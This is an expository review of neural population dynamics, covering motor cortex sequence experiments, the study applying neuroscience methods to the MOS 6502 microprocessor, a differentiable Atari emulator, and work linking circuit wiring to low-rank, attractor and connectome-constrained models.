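If inputs largely determine the path of motor cortex activity, an animal with a good enough reason might be able to change that path. In work published in 2025, Emily Oby, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to test whether monkeys could produce familiar patterns of activity in a different order. The same group of laboratories had earlier studied which patterns monkeys can produce, and had shown how hard it is for them to leave the neural manifold. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *neural population activity is a one way highway*, the aim of the 2025 work was to find evidence for an assumption common to many network models, that a circuit fixes its sequences of activity.

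The researchers first found the sequences of activity that a monkey's motor cortex naturally followed. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they then challenged the monkey to violate these sequences, for example by reversing one. The monkey could not do so, even though it could see how its activity needed to change and would be rewarded for changing it.

In the equation d*x*/d*t* = *h*(*x*) + *u*, if the circuit's rule *h* moves the state forwards without input, moving it backwards at the same speed requires a velocity of −*h*. The input *u* must then be −2*h*, which is opposite in direction to *h* and twice as strong at every point. The monkeys' failure is what one would expect if *h* accounts for most of the movement.

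The result would also make sense if *h* were weak and the monkey had little control over *u*. Other areas may have fixed sequences that the motor cortex might follow, so "the circuit" in this experiment could include the thalamus and much else. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, takes the work to show that the dynamics can't change rapidly, which leaves open whether months of practice could change them.

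### Reaching, grasping and preparation

These tests used different species, areas and tasks, and no single preparation has gone through all of them.

| Test | What a closed description predicts | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Tangling during pedalling and reaching | Similar states change in similar ways | Low tangling in the motor cortex, higher in muscles and sensory areas |
| Tangling during grasping | Similar states change in similar ways | As much tangling as in the hand's movements |
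| Releasing the mouse motor cortex from a fixed state | The same activity follows every time | The reaching pattern on some trials and not on others |
| Silencing the thalamus during a reach | Cortical activity continues on its path | Disrupted activity and movement at every stage |
| Removing connections within a network's layers | Rotations disappear | Rotations remained, through feedback from the arm |
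| Comparing trial-by-trial departures with the average path | An internal rotation appears in both | In the prefrontal cortex, the rotation probably came from inputs |
| Silencing one premotor hemisphere | The lost plan does not return | It returned, unless both hemispheres had been silenced |
| Asking monkeys to reverse a neural sequence | Reversal needs a strong opposing input | The monkeys could not reverse it |

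Motor cortex alone is not a closed system during reaching, at least in mice. "Closed given its inputs" is a reasonable working description, because the cortex's present state clearly helps determine what comes next, but researchers have measured only part of the input. In monkeys, most of the evidence is still predictive. *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* makes the case for a stronger claim, that inputs set the starting state and the cortex then runs almost by itself. A monkey's fast, practised reach may come closer to this than a mouse's reach for food. The mice also had to grab the food, which may make their movements more dependent on input. Interrupting a monkey's thalamus mid-reach would be the most direct test.

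The case for a closed description is much weaker for grasping. The latent variables that researchers have extracted don't predict their own next values well, so calling the description closed given its inputs would be mostly a guess that the right inputs exist. Recording thousands of hand-related neurons could show whether including more dimensions reveals a rule for how the activity evolves. If there is no such rule, the motor cortex may control the hand by responding continuously to signals from elsewhere.

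Experiments that disturb neural activity best support a closed description during movement preparation, but the evidence favours a larger system than researchers first recorded. One hemisphere is not a closed system, but the two together come closer to one while the animal waits to move, and the thalamus is likely a third part. This description is no longer sufficient once the signal to move arrives.

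## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor, 2017 to 2026

Arguments about the motor cortex are hard to settle partly because nobody has an independent account of how it works to check conflicting analyses against. A machine's designers know what each part is for, and researchers can use this independent knowledge, called ground truth, to test the methods themselves.

The molecular biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested the comparison in a 2002 essay that asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells the argument in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer would trace the radio's components and draw a circuit diagram with enough information to build another radio. A biologist would get a hundred radios, snip the same transistor out of each and listen. If the damaged radios buzzed, the biologist would conclude that the transistor was necessary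 for normal sound. More such experiments would produce a diagram of boxes and arrows that nobody could use to build a radio. According to Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal language that would make their claims precise enough to prove wrong.

Brown extended the story to neuroscientists who come across a computer. One neuroscientist lowers an electrode into the processor and finds a "cell" that responds to certain numbers. Another collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty video all have damaged video cards. Both findings are true, but neither explains how a computer works.

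### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned this kind of story into a real study of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuit through a microscope and traced its wiring. Their diagram included 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The voltage on one terminal of a transistor, the gate, controls whether current flows between the other two.

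A simulation based on this diagram gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no working joystick, so the chip started each game and ran it without a player.

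Computer engineering students learn a good explanation of this chip. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. Registers, which store one byte each, hold the numbers in use. The arithmetic logic unit adds or compares them, the result goes back to a register or to memory, and the cycle repeats.

Each part can in turn be explained by its own components. The arithmetic unit contains an adder, which is made of one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the first one-bit adder receives 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The second receives 1, 0 and the carry, so it also writes 0 and carries 1. The answer is 100, or 4. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards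 an explanation like this.

### One transistor at a time

They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for maps of neural connections. It sorted the transistors around three registers into types, according to which terminals connected to which and over what distance. One type contained transistors that store a bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another contained transistors that control the movement of data between the registers and a shared set of wires.

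These groups are meaningful to an engineer, so the analysis partly succeeded. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and long-range wiring. They also don't show how the chip carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording wrote that algorithms could not yet infer much about function from anatomy beyond sorting cells into types. Connectome-based models have since predicted function in some neural circuits. Jonas and Kording still considered the wiring diagram useful, because they needed it to simulate the chip.

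Jonas and Kording next lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. The chip's transistors carry out simple steps that any program can use, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. By the usual logic of lesion studies, however, some of the 186 would count as Donkey Kong transistors and others as Space Invaders transistors.

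Suppose a stuck transistor stops the adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. A game that adds only small numbers while starting, such as 3 and 4, will run normally. A game that adds 9 and 8 will get 1 instead of 17 and may crash. The lesion correctly shows that the second game needs the transistor, but it would be a mistake to call it "the transistor for the second game", because it helps carry that digit in any program, and the two games respond differently only because they add different numbers.

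To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. They plotted each transistor's spike count over the previous 100 time steps of Space Invaders against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some of their curves had a single peak, like that of an orientation-tuned cell in the visual cortex. But none of the five transistors whose curves they showed is directly related to pixel brightness.

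Jonas and Kording thought the transistors' apparent tuning to screen brightness probably came from differences between stages of the game. If a stage with a dark screen also uses one register heavily, transistors in that register will appear tuned to darkness. Marr had expected recordings from single elements of a computer to reveal little, but these recordings suggested a role that the transistors don't have.

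### Many transistors at once

Jonas and Kording then looked for patterns across 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs had almost no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors acted independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch together.

Weak pairwise correlation and strong collective correlation can occur together. Suppose each of 64 transistors switches independently in a tenth of all moments, except that all 64 switch together in one moment in a thousand. The correlation between any two is then only about 0.009. But if they were always independent, the chance of all 64 switching in the same moment would be less than one in 10⁶³. Neuroscientists have found this combination in neurons and often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The chip shows it too, although its transistors interact in a very simple way, so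 the statistics alone are weak evidence of how the parts of a system interact.

The next analysis imitated the local field potential, a signal that electrodes pick up from many neurons at once. Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching within several regions of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong. They had expected a few sharp peaks in the power spectrum. Instead, power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, much as it does in brain recordings, and each region had its own rhythms. Some neuroscientists take such a power law as evidence that the brain sits near a critical point between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the running program and contain little information about how it works.

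They used the same regional signals for Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves the forecast of another. If *X* and *Y* are the activity of two regions, the researcher first predicts *Y* from its own past and then from the past of both. When the second forecast is better, *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. On the chip this gave some right answers and some wrong ones:

| Result of the analysis | What the chip does |
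|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether a result was zero | The same |
| The registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | The same |
| In Donkey Kong, the two parts of the decoder communicate | The two parts work independently |
| In Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | It does affect them |

Two regions can falsely appear connected when they respond to the same input and one responds slightly later, because the earlier region then helps to predict the later one without influencing it. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online session where he and Jonas took readers' questions, Kording said that the statisticians who use such methods know the connections aren't causal. In his experience, the experimentalists who read their results want to treat them as causal anyway.

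The last analysis was the closest to the population methods of the previous sections. Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors for 100,000 time steps and applied non-negative matrix factorisation. Like PCA, this method rebuilds the activity of many units from a few shared signals, but neither the signals nor the weights can be negative:

*X* ≈ *WH*

*X* is the recorded activity, *H* contains the shared signals over time, and *W* contains how much of each signal is in each transistor. They chose six signals because that number gave the results easiest to interpret, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the line that indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

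The method found real variables that matter to the chip, which is a success by the standards of many population studies. But the clock only sets the timing, and the read-write line does not show what the processor does with the data. The six signals did not reveal the registers, the adder or the sequence of fetching and decoding. In a brain, the researchers would not have had the list of 25 signals to compare them with.

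Such a method would find the clock first because the clock drives many transistors on every cycle and so accounts for a lot of the activity. A single bit that determines whether the program jumps to a different instruction accounts for very little of it, yet everything that follows depends on that bit, as with the small variable *r* in the previous section.

Jonas and Kording's study gives no reason to prefer populations to single units, because recording every transistor at once did not make up for the weakness of the single-transistor methods. The study is also not evidence against every kind of population analysis. Jonas and Kording tried only one linear method of reducing dimensions and did not look for a rule that predicts the chip's next state. They accepted that newer methods might do better.

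### Whether the failure carries over to brains

One reader in the online session objected that a microprocessor has a narrow range of behaviour, while someone who studies monkeys can compare many specific actions. If a lesion impairs reaching but not grasping, the reader argued, that should reveal something about the damaged area.

A lesion that impairs one task but not another may show what the damaged part does, but the inference has the same form as "this lesion stops Donkey Kong but not Pitfall", so it depends on how the two tasks differ. Jonas and Kording agreed that their games were poor tasks for this purpose because each one uses many computations at once. Lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They replied that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and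 movement. Neuro4ML, an online course, suggests recording and disturbing the transistors only while a player tries to move left, so that researchers could follow one command from the controller to the screen.

The lesions were also crude. Each forced one transistor on, which is only one of many possible interventions. Lesioning one part at a time can miss a function that either of two parts can perform, because the function fails only when both are removed.

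NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes a stronger objection, that Jonas and Kording never tried stimulation. An experimenter who varied the voltages on one transistor would soon learn how it works. The experimenter could then set the inputs of a small group of transistors and record its outputs, which would reveal the logic gates, and then do the same for an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, these findings could give the engineer's explanation of the processor.

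This is probably right about the chip, and Jonas and Kording thought that someone might find an adder by controlling the inputs and outputs of one region. Doing the same in a brain would be harder because nobody knows where one module ends and the next begins, or whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules at all. NeuWrite West describes an attempt in larval zebrafish by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who imaged nearly every neuron while the fish swam against a simulated current, then destroyed small groups of cells with similar tuning. Some effects were surprising, such as the fish swimming more often after losing cells in an area that researchers had thought important for swimming. Stimulating small groups then showed which other cells each group could activate, which the tuning could not have shown.

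A related complaint is that none of the analyses began with a hypothesis. Physiologists usually propose explanations themselves rather than record everything and wait for an algorithm to find the answer. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, proposed an arrangement of inputs that would explain a cell's tuning. Jonas and Kording largely conceded the point, writing that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. But they doubted that guessing would always work. Someone might eventually guess the right model and test it if the brain is simple, but the search might never end if the brain is complex. Brown had drawn a similar lesson from the story of the computer, that experiments should test specific ideas about mechanism and that neuroscientists need enough training in theory to produce those ideas.

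The most serious objection is that a processor is not much like a brain. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, while brains evolved. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, points out that a radio, unlike a cell, comes with an instruction manual. The 6502 is also deterministic and does little in parallel, whereas neurons are noisy, work in parallel and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor.

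Jonas and Kording replied that most of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it has no noise, and an experimenter can measure or change anything in it. They saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

A method that fails on a chip may still work on a brain, because it may depend on a property that brains have and chips lack. When a binary counter goes from 7 to 8, it changes from 0111 to 1000, so all four digits flip although the number has changed by only one. In the visual cortex, a slightly rotated bar produces a slightly different pattern of activity. Tuning curves and linear population methods rely on this smoothness, so their failure to recover the chip's arithmetic is weak evidence that they would miss a smooth code in the cortex.

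The false discoveries are harder to dismiss because none of them depended on anything peculiar to silicon. Lesions seemed to reveal transistors specific to one game, tuning curves linked transistors to a pixel brightness they don't directly control, and Granger causality indicated a connection between two independent circuits. These errors arose because the tasks differed in several ways at once or because unrelated parts responded to the same events, and both happen in studies of brains too. A neuroscientist who gets such a result should therefore want more evidence before assigning a role to a cell.

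Jonas and Kording suggested three improvements. Experiments should isolate one computation, ideally by controlling exactly which code the chip runs during a lesion. Researchers should use theory to decide what to look for. Analysis methods should search for hierarchy, or combine data from several different processors, as a biologist compares animals. They didn't conclude that neuroscientists should stop collecting data. Jonas said in the online session that the field still needed better recording technology and faster ways to reject wrong hypotheses. Kording thought measuring tuning curves was fine but objected to thousands of laboratories doing so before anyone understood what the curves mean.

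### Fixing as a test of understanding

Jonas and Kording judged their results against a textbook explanation of the microprocessor, but nobody has such an explanation for the brain. Lazebnik's test of understanding, whether you can fix the system, may be too easy to pass. Kamoun (2017) argues in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* that biologists can "hack" an organism by editing its genome without deeply understanding how it works.

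Gurushankar and Grover tried to close this gap with a formal definition. They model a circuit as a network of nodes, each of which stores a value and updates it from the values of the nodes that feed into it. An intervention changes what one node computes at one time step. Someone who claims to have reverse engineered the circuit must supply a computer program that meets three conditions:

1. Given a desired change in the circuit's behaviour, the program returns the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or reports that no set within an agreed size would.
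2. The program is no longer than a fixed number of bits.
3. It may test only a limited number of interventions on the circuit before answering.

The second condition rules out storing every answer. An engineer could use Jonas and Kording's lesion results to find a transistor to break that would stop one game and spare the others, but only by looking through a list of what happened when each transistor was broken. A program that understood the circuit, in this sense, would work out the answer from a short description.

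One example is a square grid in which a message travels along the diagonal. To make the message come out at another node, the program traces a path from that node to the diagonal and changes the nodes on that path. The program needs to store only a pair of coordinates and one simple rule, however large the grid is.

The definition also shows why a rough map of influences isn't enough. Suppose two populations in the brain's reward network, a "hotspot" and a "coldspot", send signals to two other areas. The hotspot's signal is 10, and a clinician wants each area to receive an output of 6. If each output is the hotspot's signal minus the coldspot's, setting the coldspot's signal to 4 at its source fixes both. But if one output is the hotspot's signal *divided by* the coldspot's, that pathway needs a coldspot signal of about 1.67 while the other still needs 4, so the clinician has to intervene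 in two places. A diagram of boxes and arrows would look the same in both cases, because the hotspot raises both outputs and the coldspot lowers them.

Gurushankar and Grover proved that no algorithm can meet their definition for every circuit if the nodes can store infinitely many values. Such circuits can run any program. An algorithm that always found the smallest intervention would return "none" exactly when a circuit already behaved as desired, so it could determine whether an arbitrary program has a given behaviour. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no algorithm can do this in general.

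The proof concerns a single method for all circuits, so it leaves open whether someone could reverse engineer a particular brain or chip. It also doesn't cover circuits with a limited number of states, such as a real processor with its memory. The obstacle for those is practical, because the Atari's 128 bytes of working memory alone have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states, far too many to check one by one.

### A differentiable Atari

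In June 2026 the same family of chips became a test bed for newer methods. To explain an artificial network, researchers often compute a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. They can then map the inputs that seem to matter. Nobody can check such a map for a large trained network, however, because nobody knows the true reasons for its outputs. For *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) wanted a system that was complex, fully known and suitable for computing gradients.

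They wrote two software versions of the whole Atari console, neither of which models transistors. Each represents the processor by its registers, memory and instruction rules, and carries out addition as ordinary arithmetic. On all 64 games they tested, the memory contents and every pixel on the screen exactly matched those of an established emulator in every frame they compared.

Given the game and the joystick's movements, the current state of the registers, memory and the console's other chips is enough to predict their next state. Together they form a closed description given those inputs, one that doesn't need to include individual transistors. None of Jonas and Kording's analyses pointed to it. However, it can't predict the result of any lesion in their study, because a stuck transistor breaks the rules that the description assumes.

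Even here, the researchers had to find all the variables. One game takes random numbers from its cartridge's memory before storing anything there. The established emulator filled that memory based on the computer's clock, so the game looked different on every run. The problem showed up only on the screen, not in comparisons of the console's working memory.

Gradients were the harder part. A processor works in jumps. A branch instruction, for example, sends the program either to one place or to another, and a slight change in the input normally changes nothing at all. Maier and colleagues therefore gave each branch a smooth substitute:

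position = *p* + *gd*, where *g* = 1/(1 + e^(−*αz*))

Here *p* is the program's next position if it does not jump, *d* is the length of the jump, *z* is 1 if the condition for jumping holds and −1 if it doesn't, and *α* sets how sharp the switch is. If *p* is 100, *d* is 20, *z* is 1 and *α* is 2, then *g* is 0.88 and the smooth position is 117.6. The program still jumps to 120, so the game runs exactly as before. The researchers use the smooth formula only to compute the gradient, which is about 4.2 per unit change in *z*. This gradient describes their chosen substitute rather than the real machine, whose gradient is zero or undefined.

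They tested the idea on Space Invaders by asking which pixels depend on pushing the joystick to the right. The correct answer is the player's cannon. A straightforward gradient was zero everywhere because it cannot pass through the cannon's position, which is a whole number. This would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect. When they blurred the position across neighbouring columns, all of the gradient fell on the cannon. Tracing the gradient back from a rightward movement of the cannon to the joystick gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down.

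The failure of the straightforward gradient is more informative than the success, because a researcher without ground truth might have believed the gradient's result. The success is less impressive because Maier and colleagues knew where the gradient was getting stuck and added the blurring there. They present the test as a proof of concept. It doesn't rank explanation methods or involve a trained network, so it doesn't yet show whether newer methods would do better on this machine than the ones Jonas and Kording tried.

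## How circuit structure and population dynamics are being joined, 2018 to 2026

The Atari's registers form a closed description because engineers wired the transistors that way. In a brain, researchers have to find out which features of the wiring produce a rule for the population. Theorists have made the clearest progress with artificial networks simple enough that they can derive the rule on paper.

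### From weights to a population rule

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of *N* neurons built around connections with the weights

*J*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ / *N*

The number *n*ⱼ sets how much neuron *j* contributes to the network's feedback, and *m*ᵢ sets how strongly that feedback drives neuron *i*. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million weights, but 2,000 numbers determine them all. Mathematicians call this pattern rank-one and the sum of a few such patterns low-rank. Hopfield's memory network has a similar form, because each memory adds one rank-one pattern to the weights.

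The total input to each neuron, *x*ᵢ, follows the equation

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*φ*(*x*ⱼ)

The first term makes the input fade. The function *φ* turns a neuron's input into its firing rate, measured relative to a baseline, and levels off at 1 and −1. Substituting the weights gives

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ × (1/*N*) Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*φ*(*x*ⱼ)

Everything after the multiplication sign is a single number, the same for every neuron. The feedback can therefore push the population only in the direction *m*, and activity in all other directions fades. Once it has faded, the state is *x* = *km*, where *k* is a latent variable that follows its own equation:

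d*k*/d*t* = −*k* + (1/*N*) Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*φ*(*km*ⱼ)

Only *k* varies on the right-hand side, so *k* is a closed description of the network. Suppose every *m*ⱼ is 1, every *n*ⱼ is 2 and *φ* is the hyperbolic tangent, the function that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used. Then d*k*/d*t* = −*k* + 2 tanh(*k*). If *k* starts at 1, it rises to about 1.92, and if it starts at 3, it falls to the same value. If it starts at a negative value, it settles at about −1.92. The network can therefore remember one of two alternatives. If every *n*ⱼ were 0.5, the feedback would be too weak and all activity would die away.

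An outside input adds its own pattern, so the population's activity stays near the plane that contains *m* and the input pattern. In a simulation with 3,500 neurons, individual neurons responded in many different ways, but the first two principal components lay in that plane. The wiring explains why PCA finds two dimensions in this case.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also added random connections to make the networks more realistic. These spread activity into other directions and, if strong enough, make it chaotic. Their theory then needs a second quantity, the variance of the neurons' inputs. It also assumes a large network in which each structured connection is weak.

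### Same activity, different roles

Two networks can follow the same rule for *k* but depend on different neurons. Suppose both networks have two neurons, an *m* of (1, 1) and a *φ* that leaves its input unchanged. In network A, *n* is (1, 1), and in network B it is (2, 0).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from neuron 1 to each neuron | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight from neuron 2 to each neuron | 0.5 | 0 |
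| Rule for *k* | d*k*/d*t* = 0 | d*k*/d*t* = 0 |
| Feedback left when neuron 2 is silent | Half | All |

If both neurons start at 4, they stay at 4 in either network. Suppose an experimenter holds neuron 2 at zero for one unit of time, the time an isolated neuron takes to fall to 37 percent of its initial activity, and then releases it. In A, neuron 1 falls to 2.43 during the hold, and both neurons settle at 1.21 after the release. In B, neuron 1 stays at 4 throughout and soon brings neuron 2 back to 4 after the release.

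Recordings of undisturbed activity could not distinguish these networks, because the neurons' activity depends on *m* and *k*, which are the same in both. A neuron's effect on the network depends on *n*. A short pulse that adds 1 to neuron 2 permanently raises *k* by 0.5 in A but has no lasting effect on *k* in B, so stimulating single cells can reveal effects on the network that their tuning does not show.

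*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports that the generic artificial networks most researchers fit to real recordings also make poor predictions when an experimenter disturbs the cells with light. Adding biological details, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons with structured connections, improved some predictions in both simulated data and mouse recordings.

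### Groups of cells

In a low-rank network with random values of *m* and *n*, no neuron belongs to a distinct type. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2020) asked in *Complementary roles of dimensionality and population structure in neural computations* when a network needs distinct types. They trained artificial networks on tasks from neuroscience and worked out how the networks solved them. A single population was enough for various tasks if its activity had enough dimensions. Tasks that required a flexible mapping from inputs to outputs needed several populations.

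The groups matter because an input can change a group's gain, which is how much its firing changes in response to a small extra input. With the hyperbolic tangent, an extra input of 0.1 raises a neuron's activity by about 0.1 if its input was zero, but by only about 0.006 if its input was already 2. If one group carried evidence about motion to a choice variable and another carried evidence about colour, a cue that added 2 to the motion group's inputs would make the choice depend mostly on colour. If every cell carried both kinds of evidence equally, the cue would weaken both.

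This mechanism gives cell identity a role that the strongest Hopfieldian view leaves out. Silencing the motion group would impair judgements of motion but spare judgements of colour, even if the population's activity looked much the same in both tasks beforehand. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more realistic model, of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, in which groups also appeared. Training organised the inhibitory connections into distinct groups with an outsized influence on the network's activity. The model learned only from brief responses to moving gratings, but it also reproduced responses to natural scenes.

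### Finding a small circuit in a large one

Barack and Krakauer defend the Hopfieldian view of cognition in *Two views on the cognitive brain*. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) reply in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* that manifolds and circuits are inseparable. A manifold summarises activity, but an experimenter can't use it to predict the effect of disturbing the cells unless it is linked to the connections between them.

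They make this link through a latent circuit, a small network whose nodes are patterns of activity across many neurons. In the linear case, the small circuit has connections *A*, and a matrix *Q* says how strongly each neuron takes part in each pattern. The connections of the large network are then

*J* = *QAQ*ᵀ

where *Q*ᵀ is *Q* with its rows and columns exchanged. A connection from node 1 to node 2 becomes a set of weights spread over the whole population, through which activity in the first pattern drives activity in the second. Researchers can therefore turn a proposed change to the small circuit into a specific change to the large one and test whether it has the predicted effect.

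*Latent Circuit Inference from Heterogeneous Neural Responses During Cognitive Tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) extended the approach to nonlinear networks by estimating *A* and *Q* together from the neurons' responses. In artificial networks trained on a context-dependent decision, the method and a regression analysis gave contradictory accounts of how the networks represented irrelevant evidence. The results of perturbing the networks supported only the latent-circuit account. Mante and colleagues had used regression to find their motion and colour axes, so this result is a reason to test those axes by intervention, although it doesn't show that their conclusions about the monkeys were wrong.

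Low-dimensional activity is still weak evidence for low-rank wiring. Langdon and colleagues present low-rank networks as one candidate among many, and two trained networks can produce similar population activity with different connections. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* found two- or three-dimensional activity in networks trained on simple tasks with no restriction on the rank of their weights. The low dimensionality seemed to come from the simplicity of the tasks, much as Gao and Ganguli's theory would suggest.

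### The fly's compass

The best biological match between a manifold and a circuit is in the fruit fly, which tracks its heading with neurons called E-PG cells. Their branches form a ring in the brain. At any moment a few neighbouring cells are active, and this "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The bump's position represents the heading as a single angle.

More than 20 years before anyone could trace the connections, theorists had proposed a circuit that would work this way, called a ring attractor:

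1. Neighbouring heading cells excite one another, which keeps the bump going when there is no input.
2. Inhibition reaches all the way around the ring, which prevents a second bump.
3. Two sets of rotation cells receive signals from the heading cells and send signals back, one set to the next cells clockwise and the other to the next cells anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active and moves the bump.

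Researchers later reconstructed the fly's wiring with electron microscopes and found this arrangement, including the predicted offset connections of the rotation cells, which anatomists call P-EN neurons. When experimenters used light to create a new bump, the existing one disappeared, which supported the second part of the model. The angle is therefore close to a closed description, given inputs about turning and visual landmarks, and the wiring explains why. The real circuit contains many cell types that the original model didn't need.

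In mice, the activity of heading cells also forms a ring in state space, but the cells are scattered across several brain regions and do not form an anatomical ring. They appear to lack the strong mutual excitation in the simplest model. Other models produce the same ring with structured inhibition instead, so finding the ring in the activity does not identify the circuit that produces it.

Grid cells, found near the hippocampus, are an intermediate case. Each fires when an animal stands at any corner of an imaginary grid of equilateral triangles. The joint activity of grid cells with the same spacing stays on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, even during sleep. Since a sleeping animal receives no changing information about its location, this suggests that connections between neurons keep the activity on the torus, but nobody has mapped those connections.

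Researchers can map every connection in artificial networks trained to track position, some of which develop units like grid cells. The connections of any one unit look disordered, but when researchers sorted the units by their tuning and averaged over many, they found local excitation and broad inhibition, as in the older models. Langdon and colleagues think this structure would have been extremely hard to find without those models, which fits the limited results of analysing the microprocessor's wiring.

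### Pushing activity along a line

Experimenters can test for an attractor in a mammal's brain without a complete wiring diagram if they can stimulate selected cells. Earlier work found signs of an approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus of male mice during aggressive encounters. Position along the line might encode how intense the aggressive state is, and slow decay along it might explain why the state persists.

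In 2024, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by stimulating chosen neurons in mice that were watching other mice fight. When they stimulated cells that contributed to the line, the effects of successive pulses added up and the activity persisted. When they pushed activity off the line, it quickly returned. Similarly, adding 1 to both neurons in the two-neuron network A would move its activity permanently along its line, whereas adding 1 to one neuron and subtracting 1 from the other would have no lasting effect.

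An area that merely followed a slow input would not have retained the effect of a pulse. Vinograd and colleagues also found that the cells contributing to the line selectively influenced one another, and that the line was more stable in mice where this influence was stronger. They measured influence by stimulating one cell and observing others, so some of it could have passed through cells they did not observe. In a later synthesis, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) proposed that line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of several internal states.

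### Predicting activity from a wiring diagram

A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons, but it doesn't directly show how strong each connection is or how each neuron responds to its inputs. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate both by requiring a model to perform the circuit's task.

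Their model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections from the connectome and assumed that neurons of the same type had the same properties, which left only 734 unknown parameters. They then trained 50 versions of the model to detect motion in film sequences, without using recordings of neural activity.

Physiologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types responded more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells detect moving bright and dark edges. Accurate predictions across both tests required both the wiring and the task. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the models still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light but did poorly on direction of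 motion. Models that included only which cell types connect to which also did poorly.

The trained models all detected motion about equally well, but not all by the same mechanism. One type of T4 cell prefers upward motion in real flies. In some models it did too, in others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. In the models where it preferred downward motion, the roles of two cell types that inhibit T4 were also reversed. Knowing the T4 cell's real preference ruled out this reversed mechanism, and so also settled how the two inhibitory cell types respond.

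In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar developed a theory of when a connectome can be used to predict neural activity. They compared a "teacher" network, representing the real brain, with a "student" that had the same connections but unknown cell properties. According to the abstract of their talk in the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), the connectome often wasn't enough to determine the activity, even when the student could perform the same task. Training the student to match recordings from a small subset of neurons could make its other neurons match too, and the theory can be used to identify which neurons are most useful to record.

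Network B shows how this can happen. With the same wiring, the memory slowly fades if both neurons respond 10 percent less strongly to their inputs, and grows if they respond 10 percent more strongly. A recording of neuron 1 would show which case holds. It would also be enough to predict neuron 2's activity, because neuron 2 only follows neuron 1.

Sparse wiring makes a network's responses easier to predict because it leaves fewer possible mechanisms. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They gave a model only the wiring and the task, then compared its responses with the true ones. The median correlation was 0.85 when each neuron had 10 percent of the possible connections and 0.38 when it had 80 percent. Adding estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

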